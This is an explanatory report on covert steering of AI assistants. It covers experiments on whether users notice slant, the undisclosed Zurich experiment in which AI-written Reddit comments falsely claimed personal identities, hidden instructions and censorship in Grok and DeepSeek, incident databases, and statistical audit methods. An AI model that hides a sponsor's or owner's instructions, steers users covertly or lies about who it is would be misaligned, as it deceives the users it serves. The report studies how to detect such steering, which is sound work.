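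Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested an even subtler slant in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some people read Wikipedia's version. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, written with no political instruction, with a liberal framing or with a conservative one. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

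Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47, compared with 3.57 for readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, 3.67 for the liberal ones and 3.36 for the conservative ones. The experiment tested whether the summaries influenced readers, not whether readers noticed the slant. A reader would have trouble noticing this kind of slant, because fact-checking would not reveal it and nobody read both versions of the same event. The slant in the ordinary summaries probably wasn't covert steering, since nobody had asked GPT-4o for it.

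### Noticing things that were not there

People also report noticing things that never happened. In late July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). One group saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and 97.8% of them said they had seen it. But 29.5% of the group without a label also said they had seen one, so the 97.8% figure may overstate how many people noticed the label.

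These people were probably not careless. At least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so a label would not have surprised them, and some may have remembered one because they expected it. False memories of a label may be more common than false reports of bias. Still, any study that asks people whether they noticed something needs a control group that was not exposed to it.

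The share of users who report a slant can be much higher than the share who really notice one. Suppose a share *d* of users notice a slant, and a share *a* of the rest say they did anyway. The share who report a slant is then *d* + *a*(1 − *d*). In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% reported one. If *a* is 30%, about 34% really noticed. If *a* is 50%, only 8% did. A survey of people who had all used a biased chatbot could not distinguish these two cases.

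The book experiment allows a rough check of this kind. The published scores imply that about one in ten people reported bias even when the system merely listed sponsored books first. Their accuracy in identifying the favoured books was only 24.4% with the search page and 37.6% with the neutral chatbot, compared with about 20% for guessing. With the subtle chatbot, 14.6% reported bias, only about three to five points more, but their accuracy was 68.0%. So a small group did notice the subtle promotion, while others who reported bias would probably have suspected almost any shopping assistant.

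This makes it harder for users' suspicions to expose a slanted assistant. If 10,000 people used the subtle chatbot, around 1,460 might suspect it, but about 1,000 would also suspect the neutral chatbot if the same number of people used it. A journalist who received some of these complaints would struggle to tell whether they concerned the subtle chatbot or the neutral one, because each customer could offer only a feeling and a list of plausible recommendations. By contrast, one screenshot of Grok's reply about baseball convinced anyone who saw it.

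### The covert test on Reddit

Participants in an experiment may pay more or less attention than usual. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a test on people who were arguing for their own reasons. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used 34 accounts to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the forum's users or moderators.

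*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed 1,532 of these comments. For each post, the original researchers' system wrote 16 possible replies, used a language model to choose the best, and posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on other models' guesses about the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, based on the user's earlier posts. In about 43% of the comments, the account falsely claimed a personal identity or experience.

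According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the test had ended. The moderators told the forum on 26 April, and Reddit banned the accounts after moderators and users objected. So the test came to light because the researchers disclosed it, after about four months of posting. Some users may well have suspected that they were arguing with a machine, but no such suspicion stopped the test. During the test, users awarded the accounts "deltas", the forum's mark for a reply that changed someone's mind. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account.

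The case is only partly about slant. Users failed to expose the comments as AI-written, but they could see that the comments were one-sided, since people come to the forum for one-sided replies. Someone who asks an assistant for neutral advice doesn't expect a one-sided answer. The case does show that a large, argumentative audience reading in public can go months without exposing an undisclosed AI system. Public visibility helped expose Grok's odd replies within hours, but these comments were on topic and looked much like what people expected to read.

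Spreading the comments across 1,515 threads probably also helped them go unnoticed, since hardly any thread contained more than one. The whole collection shows patterns. Half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long, for instance, and they relied more on outside sources and less on personal experience than human comments on the forum did. Someone who read only one couldn't see these patterns, just a medium-length comment that cited a source.

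### What one user cannot see

Users of a private assistant have even more trouble noticing a slant. Suppose two hotels are equally good, and an honest assistant recommends each half the time. A slanted assistant recommends the Grand, which pays for the favour, 60% of the time. A user who asks once and hears about the Grand learns almost nothing about whether the assistant is slanted, because an honest one would give the same answer half the time.

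Asking again helps only a little. If a user asks five times, the honest assistant has a 50% chance of recommending the Grand at least three times, and the slanted one has a 68% chance. Even five recommendations out of five would be weak evidence, because that happens about 3% of the time with the honest assistant and 8% with the slanted one. Few people ask the same question five times anyway. Among 10,000 users who each ask once, the slanted assistant would recommend the Grand about 6,000 times instead of 5,000. That difference is far too large to be chance, but only someone who collects and compares the answers can see it.

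The example also makes slant easier to detect than it is for real users, because it assumes that the hotels are equally good. In reality the Grand might deserve 60% or 80% of the recommendations, so a customer who kept a careful tally would still need to know what an unslanted assistant would have recommended. Friends who compare their answers have a similar problem. If one mentioned children and the other a tight budget, the assistant had a good reason to recommend different hotels.

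Omissions, like the one that WhatsApp's note about regulators called for, are worse, because there is nothing in the answer to count.

### Does steering work when nobody notices?

Steering could go unnoticed and still have very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for an eight-week experiment. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot but then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

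Eight weeks of covert steering moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a two-way question about the policy. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were about equal in size, the covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change people's minds about an economic policy covertly. It is better evidence than a short survey experiment would give, because people used the chatbot for weeks and the topic came up only if they raised it. The average also includes anyone who noticed the steering, so it measures the effect of attempted covert steering, not just steering that went unnoticed.

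The average may be this small because the hidden arguments were weak, or because people rarely talked to the chatbot about the policy and so rarely saw those arguments. Velez and colleagues think survey experiments overstate the danger because chatbots cannot force users into overtly persuasive conversations. But some topics come up more often than others. Someone with a chronic illness may ask an assistant about it every day, which would give a slant in those answers many more chances to influence that person.

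The comparison with the historical summaries supports the same conclusion. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) quotes Karell as saying that the effects were modest but "could compound" if somebody often used chatbots for facts. The stealth chatbot's effect did not compound much over eight weeks. GPT-4o's ordinary summaries moved opinions by 0.14 standard deviations in one sitting, about four times as much as the stealth chatbot did in eight weeks. However, everyone in the history experiment had to read the slanted text and answered related questions straight afterwards. That experiment therefore shows how a slant can affect people who encounter it, while the eight-week experiment is closer to ordinary use, where people may not encounter the slant at all.

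Existing opinions probably matter too. The stealth chatbot argued against a view that each person already held. In the budget exercise by Fisher and colleagues, people had to make a decision that few of them had ever thought about. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot gave veterans' services 5.5% more on average than they had first planned, and education 5.7% less. A slant might therefore sway people more on an unfamiliar law or a new candidate than on a familiar economic dispute, though nobody has yet run the eight-week experiment on an unfamiliar topic.

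#### Purchases are different

The political result is weak evidence about shopping. In the book experiment, the subtle chatbot moved choices by 14 points relative to the neutral chatbot in a single session. Shoppers often act on advice within minutes, so the effect does not have to last. Most also have no settled opinion about a book they have just heard of, and the assistant can control which alternatives they consider.

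The stakes were low, though. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book they had picked, and more than 60% of each group took the dollar. People who care so little about a choice may be easy to steer, but they might check more carefully before buying something expensive, such as a refrigerator.

A slanted assistant can sway people even when they have money at stake. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot's preference was fairly obvious, though, so the experiment doesn't directly test subtle steering.

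#### Would noticing help?

If people can correct for a slant they notice, steering should be much more effective when it goes unnoticed. The evidence for this is mixed. In the political experiment, people who recognised the chatbot's bias shifted about as much as those who didn't, although the groups were small and the researchers could not control who noticed. Labels and a warning reduced sponsored book choices by only 5.7 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Greubel and colleagues found that their chatbot was just as influential when they presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect.

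Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that showing people a chatbot's actual instructions made it less persuasive. The chatbot moved people's support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, 13.1 points when it was labelled as AI, and 6.3 points when people saw both the label and the instructions. The instructions they saw included the position the chatbot would defend, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its goal. The experiment tested these together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. People may tolerate an assistant with an interest but react badly to one with orders to hide it. If so, their response to a "Sponsored" label would be a poor guide to how they would respond if they discovered covert steering, because the label reveals an interest but no attempt to hide it.

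## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they leave out?

Some complaints about slanted assistants reach the press, and AI incident databases collect the resulting articles. These databases are the closest thing to a public list of what has gone wrong with AI, so someone counting cases of covert steering would probably start with them.

Researchers mostly use three AI incident databases. One of them, the AI Incident Database, relies on people to submit material, mainly news articles, for editors to check. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contained 1,460 incidents. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from just 123 named contributors, mostly after they happened to read an article about something that went wrong.

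The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger, automated database. Software groups news articles about the same event, and language models decide whether each group describes an incident. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The third database is AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", where people review the entries. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three databases, merged duplicates and removed OECD records that involved no actual harm, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016.

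### One event at a time

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. AIAAIC's definition is stricter and requires a "sudden" event that "becomes public", which excludes undiscovered cases. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from these two databases in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They point out that harms that build up over months or years, without a single triggering event, are unlikely to appear in either database.

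Subtle steering often does harm without any distinct event to record. Suppose a travel assistant has recommended a sponsor's flights slightly too often for two years. Many customers have lost a little money, but nothing notable happened on any one day, so a database editor would struggle to enter an incident date.

The OECD's definition is broader, since it also covers a "circumstance" or a series of events. But the monitor finds incidents by grouping news articles in four-day windows. If articles about one affair appear more than four days apart, the monitor may list them as separate incidents. A story that emerges slowly is therefore likely to be split up, if it appears at all.

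A persistent slant in a model's answers can be recorded as an incident once somebody publishes a study of it. *Incident 1188* in the AI Incident Database concerns a report published on 25 June 2025 by the American Security Project, a think tank that had asked chatbots about sensitive topics in English and Chinese. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave answers in line with Chinese Communist Party propaganda or censorship. They had presumably been giving such answers for some time, but a database had nothing to record until the report came out.

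### The entries that concern steering

The AI Incident Database has at least three entries that bear on covert steering: the think tank's report and two of the Grok episodes. The OECD monitor has at least four, including two on DeepSeek. These are minimum counts because neither database has a separate category for such cases. The AI Incident Database sorts incidents into seven broad kinds of risk, such as misinformation, or privacy and security, and a steering case could fall under several.

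| Case | Database | How the entry describes it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | AI Incident Database | False or misleading information, caused intentionally by a human | Off-topic replies |
| The same case | OECD monitor | A malfunction that spread misinformation | Off-topic replies |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | AI Incident Database | Discrimination and toxicity, caused unintentionally by the AI | Extreme posts |
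| The same case | OECD monitor | Hate speech that violated human rights | Extreme posts |
| Several chatbots on China, June 2025 | AI Incident Database | Answers in line with propaganda or censorship | A think tank's tests |
| DeepSeek on topics sensitive in China, 2025 (two entries) | OECD monitor | Censorship, alongside privacy complaints | Refusals that anyone could see |

The two databases list different causes for the May case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072*, which collects 22 news reports, lists the cause as human and intentional. The OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025) calls the same replies a "glitch" and describes the chatbot as malfunctioning. A search of both databases for deliberate acts would find the case only in the AI Incident Database. Software assigned the labels in both, and the OECD warns that its monitor's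 entries don't represent its official views.

For July, the AI Incident Database lists the AI as the cause and the harm as unintentional. That is reasonable for Grok's praise of Hitler, but it leaves out the rightward tilt that came before it. The tilt does appear in the title of the OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), but the software's stated reason for counting one of the articles as an incident is that Grok published antisemitic statements and calls for violence. The software would have had less basis for counting a quieter tilt with no such posts.

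The DeepSeek entries describe steering that users could see. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Censors Tiananmen Content, Shares Data with Beijing* (2025) reports that the model refused even basic questions about the date 4 June, and a user who gets a refusal at least knows that the model is avoiding a subject. The OECD's earlier entry, *Chinese AI Chatbot DeepSeek Faces Global Bans Over Privacy and Censorship Concerns* (2025), is mainly about organisations that banned the chatbot, and the bans probably made it news.

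Of these entries, only those on the May replies clearly concern a deliberate change that the public did not know about. Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore critics of Musk and Trump is at least as clear a case, but it seems to appear in the AI Incident Database only in passing, in a Verge article about the May replies. Perhaps nobody submitted it, or it was hard to say whom it had harmed. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that the database does not define harm strictly and asks contributors only for a "plausible argument" that some occurred. Such an argument is easier to make about a racist rant than about a name missing from a list of people who spread misinformation.

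The databases also contain little evidence about intent. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged official responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found a response for only 5.8% of new incidents.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters. For the travel assistant that favours a sponsor, they would work roughly like this:

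1. Detection: a customer has to notice that something is wrong, for example by finding a much cheaper flight elsewhere.
2. Attribution: the customer has to blame the assistant, and not bad luck or a change in prices. To recognise steering, they also have to suspect that somebody wanted the bad advice.
3. Recording: evidence has to exist and survive. The customer may close the chat without saving it, and the operator may rewrite the system prompt.
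4. Disclosure: the evidence has to reach somebody who will report it. Employees may have the best evidence and the most to lose.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report, which is less likely if it appears in a small forum or in a language that few contributors read.
6. Scope: the case has to fit the database's definition. An editor might decide that an overpriced ticket is ordinary advertising.

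A case must pass all six filters, so its chance of being recorded is the product of its chances of passing each one. If the filters are independent and each lets through half of the cases, the database records 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, of them. If each lets through 90%, it records 0.9⁶, or 53%. These rates are illustrative, and the real ones are unknown.

Small advantages at each filter compound into a large one. If one kind of case passes each of six filters 90% of the time and another passes each 50% of the time, the first is less than twice as likely to pass any one filter but 34 times as likely to be in the database. A single strict filter can also keep most cases out. If detection passes only 2% of cases and the other five filters each pass 90%, the database records about 1.2% of cases, however careful its editors are.

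The filters are unlikely to be independent, because a case that is easy to notice is usually also easy to explain, save and report. Suppose half of all cases are crude and pass each filter 90% of the time, while the other half are subtle and pass each one 10% of the time. On average, each filter still passes half of all cases, but the database now records about 27% of them, rather than the 1.6% expected if the filters were independent. Almost all of the recorded cases are crude, because only one in a million subtle cases passes every filter.

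Mengesha and colleagues assess qualitatively which cases are likely to be recorded. One of their examples of a likely case is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and whose maker issues a statement, which describes Grok in May 2025 well. Harms that are slow, subtle and spread over many people are among the unlikely cases. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

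### What researchers find when they look elsewhere

Other researchers who use these databases also warn about missing cases. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Sexualised depiction was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 cases. The researchers caution that this ranking reflects what gets into public reports. They consider harms such as emotional dependency and subtle persuasion "structurally underreported" because these build up in private and rarely produce a reportable event. Subtle persuasion is close to what covert steering does, but they infer the underreporting from how reporting works, not from a measurement of the missing cases.

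In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) compared the AI Incident Database with reports on X of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. They collected about 3.4 million posts that contained screenshots or links to chats, and used language models to pick out the credible reports. They found 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, only a small fraction of which were in the database. The database has about 1,460 incidents of every kind from its entire history.

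The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. The researchers scored each incident from 0 to 9, and 516 of the 698 got a 5, the lowest score that counted, so some of those may be ordinary mistakes by coding assistants. But many users never post about odd behaviour, and employees often can't share their work chats. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly higher than they found, but that nobody can say how much higher without access to developers' internal data.

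The study's method would need changes to detect covert steering. The search terms included words for shock and fear, which people are unlikely to use about an answer that seems normal. The scoring guide also classes any "political bias complaint" as "noise", along with misunderstandings and made-up facts, so a correct complaint about a slanted chatbot would have been discarded with the mistaken ones. That exclusion makes sense in a study of scheming, since a biased answer isn't evidence that a model has goals of its own.

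### Would reporting laws catch it?

News coverage would matter less if companies had to report cases themselves. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers (roughly, operators) of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report them to the EU's AI Office, but deployers of those models need not. An operator that hides a sales instruction in a chatbot built on such a model would therefore have no duty to report it, unless the chatbot itself counted as high-risk.

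Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Even a case that met the definition might not become public, because reports go to the authorities, who don't have to publish them.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, are narrower. They apply to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. They don't cover a chatbot that flatters its owner or favours a sponsor. The May 2025 change to Grok might come closest to qualifying, because xAI said it was unauthorised, which sounds a little like a security breach. The same change would not have been a breach if xAI's management had ordered it.

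Voluntary reports on misalignment, such as OpenAI's of September 2026, are also unlikely to cover deliberate slant. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a misaligned system as one whose goals differ from what its developers or deployers intend. By that definition, a model that follows a secret instruction to favour its developer isn't misaligned, because it does what the developer wants.

All of these arrangements rely on companies to report themselves, which a company that tilts a model on purpose is unlikely to do.

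Companies listed in the US must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The companies judge which risks qualify, so their filings give some idea of what they disclose when the decision is left to them. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with filings by the companies involved. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power, a category that would probably include a political slant. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

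### Why a count is only a minimum

Because databases miss so many cases, Mengesha and colleagues treat a database's count as a lower bound on the true total. They applied this to conversations in which an American user sought support and a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024. Using figures from OpenAI and estimates of how many people use chatbots, they put the real number of such conversations at about 2.4 million. That estimate assumes, among other things, that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, but it would have to be about a million times too high for the database to have recorded every case. Such conversations mostly enter the databases only when somebody has come to physical harm.

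Database entries need some checking before their count can serve even as a lower bound. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. A lower bound for covert steering would also have to exclude cases where the slant was unintended.

The self-harm estimate was possible because OpenAI had published data on how often its users showed signs of suicidal intent and how its models responded. For covert steering, the company doing the steering would usually have the best data.

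When such data are missing, Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking experts for a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or if the experts can't agree, they recommend giving no estimate. A range that wide doesn't establish even roughly how large the number is, so a figure from the middle of it would look far better founded than it was. They regard abstaining as a finding because it shows where data are needed.

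The six filters can easily produce a range that wide. Suppose a database contains ten cases of some kind, and we know only that each filter passes between 40% and 90% of the cases that reach it. The ten cases would imply a total of about 19 if every filter passed 90%, and about 2,400, or 130 times as many, if every filter passed 40%.

Trends can be easier to estimate than totals, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. If a database recorded 2% of cases every year, twice as many entries would mean about twice as many cases. But attention to steering has probably grown, since journalists had more reason to look for it after the Grok scandals. Mengesha and colleagues say that intentional harms are especially hard for their method, because attackers don't announce themselves and nobody reports failed attempts. They could not classify the trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial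 firms or for deepfake scams. Their software for searching the databases does not report a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches, and covert steering would probably not meet that threshold either.

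## How small a slant can an outside audit find?

Outside auditors can test a model without waiting for a complaint or a news story. The smallest slant they can find depends on how many answers they collect, which topics they cover and what they compare the answers with.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an update has made a travel assistant favour one hotel. The auditor asks the old and new versions for recommendations and counts how often each names that hotel. The two counts will differ a little by chance even if nothing has changed. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, which they call the significance level. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of answers needed from each version is then roughly:

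n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of answers that name the hotel before and after the update. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much the answers vary by chance. For a shift from 50% to 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.16) ÷ 0.09, or about 36 answers.

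| Share before | Share after | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 36 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 51% | 39,000 |

*Statistical primer*, a guide for clinical researchers, gives a slightly different formula that requires 39 answers in the first row, but the two formulas give nearly the same results for small shifts. Because the formula divides by the square of the shift, detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many answers.

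The second row matches the earlier example of the Grand, the hotel that paid to be recommended 60% of the time. Detecting that slant takes about 770 answers, 385 from each version. An auditor who already knew that an honest assistant would name the Grand exactly half the time would need only about 194, all from the suspect version.

A test that finds nothing may have been too small. With 100 answers from each version, the auditor would miss the shift to 60% about 70% of the time. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI models that edit program code, had this problem with one model. It measured an effect of 27.6 points, but that comparison could reliably detect only effects of at least 34.9 points, so it could neither establish a 27.6-point effect nor rule one out.

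### Why repeating a question adds little

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to one question are not. Suppose the auditor collects 1,560 answers by asking ten questions 156 times each. If one question mentions a swimming pool and only the Grand has one, all 156 answers to it may name the Grand for that reason alone. From the repeats, the auditor learns precisely how the model answers those ten questions, but little about how it answers others.

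*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates chance variation between questions from chance variation between answers to the same question. Repeating questions reduces only the second kind. In one of the paper's examples, the model's chance of giving a certain answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the result by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds. Under the same assumptions, the auditor's 1,560 answers give a result only about as precise as one answer to each of 30 separate questions would.

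Questions that closely resemble each other, such as one question asked in ten languages, cause the same trouble. When Miller allowed for this in three standard tests of Anthropic's models, the margin of error grew by 10% in one test and more than tripled in another. An auditor needs nine times as many answers to bring a tripled margin of error back to its original size.

Asking each question several times still helps when good questions are scarce. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions could detect a difference between two models as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. Those figures depend on asking both models the same questions, which cancels out some of the variation between questions. If the auditor cares about only one question, such as what a chatbot tells people who are locked out of their accounts, asking that question hundreds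 of times is the right approach.

### When the slant affects only a few topics

A slant may also be large but confined to topics that the auditor never asks about. If it affects 1% of topics, the chance that *n* randomly chosen topics include at least one affected one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 39% for 50 topics, 63% for 100 and 95% for about 300. If the slant affects one topic in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 topics for a 95% chance.

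Nobody has a complete list of topics to sample from, so auditors choose the ones they think of. This can work better than random sampling if they guess the motive correctly, because a company that steers its chatbot probably does so on subjects that affect its own interests. It works worse if the steering affects a topic auditors are unlikely to think of, such as WhatsApp's advice to people who have lost their phone number.

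To find a slant, an auditor needs to include an affected topic and collect enough answers about it. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% on each of 300 topics takes about 1,560 answers per topic from each of the two model versions, or 936,000 in all.

Testing 300 topics also produces false alarms. At 5% significance, a model with no slant would fail on about 15 of them. If three topics really were slanted, the auditor would on average flag 2.4 of those along with about 15 unslanted ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

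*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm, while the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged topics. Holm's method holds the most striking result to the strictest significance level, 5% divided by the number of tests. With 300 topics, that raises the number of answers needed per version and topic from 1,560 to about 4,200, for a total of about 2.5 million. It usually takes fewer answers to run the ordinary test on every topic and then collect fresh answers for the topics it flags.

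Even millions of answers are affordable. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models about the US presidential election almost daily from July to November 2024. They collected more than 16 million answers (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). Including free credits from two of the developers, the study cost about $45,000, or less than a third of a cent per answer. At that price, 2.5 million answers would cost about $7,000. Longer answers would cost more, since the study limited them to about 100 words.

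### The baseline problem

Finding something to compare a suspect model with is harder. An earlier version works well if an update introduced the slant, but if the model was released with it, the auditor has no clean version to use. The auditor can instead compare the model's answers about opposing political sides, but then has to decide which subjects deserve equal treatment. The auditor can also compare it with other developers' models, but those learned from much of the same web text and may share the slant.

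Such comparisons cannot establish intent. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots on contested political issues. One was Arya, which the company Gab markets around Christian and conservative values. Arya frequently gave left-leaning answers, which is presumably not what Gab wanted. An auditor who knew nothing about Gab might have taken these answers as evidence that the company was steering its chatbot to the left.

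### Comparing versions over time

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect changes in a chatbot's instructions from its answers alone:

1. The auditor picks a topic and writes five questions about it, such as what role religious leaders should play in a crisis.
2. The auditor asks each question several times, and does the same again later.
3. Software converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measures how far the average of the first batch is from the average of the second.
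4. The software then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the two batches. If the shuffled batches are hardly ever as different as the real ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Kröger and Barkett simulated the later batch by giving the model a biased system prompt. In 650 comparisons on four models, the method detected 444 of 454 biased prompts and raised false alarms in 5 of the 196 comparisons where the prompt had not changed.

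Some of the biased prompts made the model sympathise with a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, and told it not to say so. The method detected 185 of these 186 prompts, even though its questions were about general political issues such as economic inequality. This worked only because the conspiracy theory affected answers about other subjects, a form of leakage. An instruction with a narrow condition, like WhatsApp's note about privacy law, would not have changed the answers about inequality.

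These results don't show how small a slant the method can detect, because every biased prompt gave the model a belief that could colour almost any answer. Kröger and Barkett note that the method is sensitive enough for even typing errors in a system prompt to set it off. An alarm therefore shows that something has changed, but not that the answers have become more slanted, and developers often update their chatbots for other reasons. Running the test daily on one topic at 5% significance would also produce about 18 false alarms a year.

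The election study shows that a change can be hard to explain even with a nearly daily record of answers. Cen and colleagues wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. Using embeddings, they found sudden, lasting shifts in the answers on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October 2024. The October shift appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI's switch to a new version of that model. They found no clear explanation for the other two.

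The September changes were mild. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers had stated that it was impossible to predict how men and women would vote, and after 3 September they typically began with an apology for being unable to predict this. Several Anthropic and OpenAI models changed that same day, although the researchers had requested a fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two rivals seem unlikely to have quietly altered their models on the same date, so a change in the researchers' own software may be responsible, but nobody has established the cause.

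The answers also varied from day to day for no known reason, even though the researchers had set the models' randomness as low as possible. An auditor has to measure this variation before treating any difference as a sign of steering.

The study leaves a public record of how 12 models answered in 2024, which would help anyone who later suspected that one of them had changed. But developers have since replaced these models, and the new ones need their own baselines. Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, told Kulp that such studies should become "a staple of every election happening in the US".

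### Comparing opposing sides

An auditor without an earlier version of a model can compare how the model treats the two sides of a dispute. Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, did this with 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to describe both subjects in a pair as good, bad, right and wrong in turn, using five wordings for each, which made 1,000 matched pairs of questions. GPT-5.5 then judged how much the framing differed within each pair of answers.

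A model that always framed its answers alike would score 100% on what the paper calls sentiment consistency. Seven leading models scored from 25.2% (Grok 4.3) to 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast).

These scores depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.5 scored almost 13 points higher than Grok 4.3 when it judged the answers itself, but three points lower when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same answers. The wording of the questions mattered even more. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% when asked to argue that something was good or bad, but 18% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad it was.

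The audit also assumes that the subjects in each pair deserve similar treatment. The pairs include Karl Marx and Adam Smith, drag shows and beauty pageants, and the supermarket chain Whole Foods and the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. A fair assessment of two people or policies will sometimes be harsher on one of them, so even an honest model might not score 100%. The score also doesn't show which side a model favours, so a model that switched from favouring the left to favouring the right by the same amount would keep the same score.

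Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a similar evaluation with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for a persuasive essay on each side of a debate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

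Anthropic treats the top four models as about equally even-handed. That is sensible, because reliably distinguishing 95% from 97% would take about 1,500 independent pairs per model. Anthropic also warns that results can vary between runs by somewhat more than the published margins of error.

Anthropic published its questions, and Phan and colleagues used them to test newer models in 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 90%, but their sentiment consistency was 38.0% and 39.3%. An auditor could call the same model nearly even-handed or badly inconsistent, depending on the definition of bias, and collecting more answers would not resolve the disagreement.

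Grok 4.3 scored 53% on Anthropic's questions, compared with 96% for Grok 4 in Anthropic's own test. The two tests may have differed in details such as the system prompt, but sampling error could hardly explain a 43-point gap.

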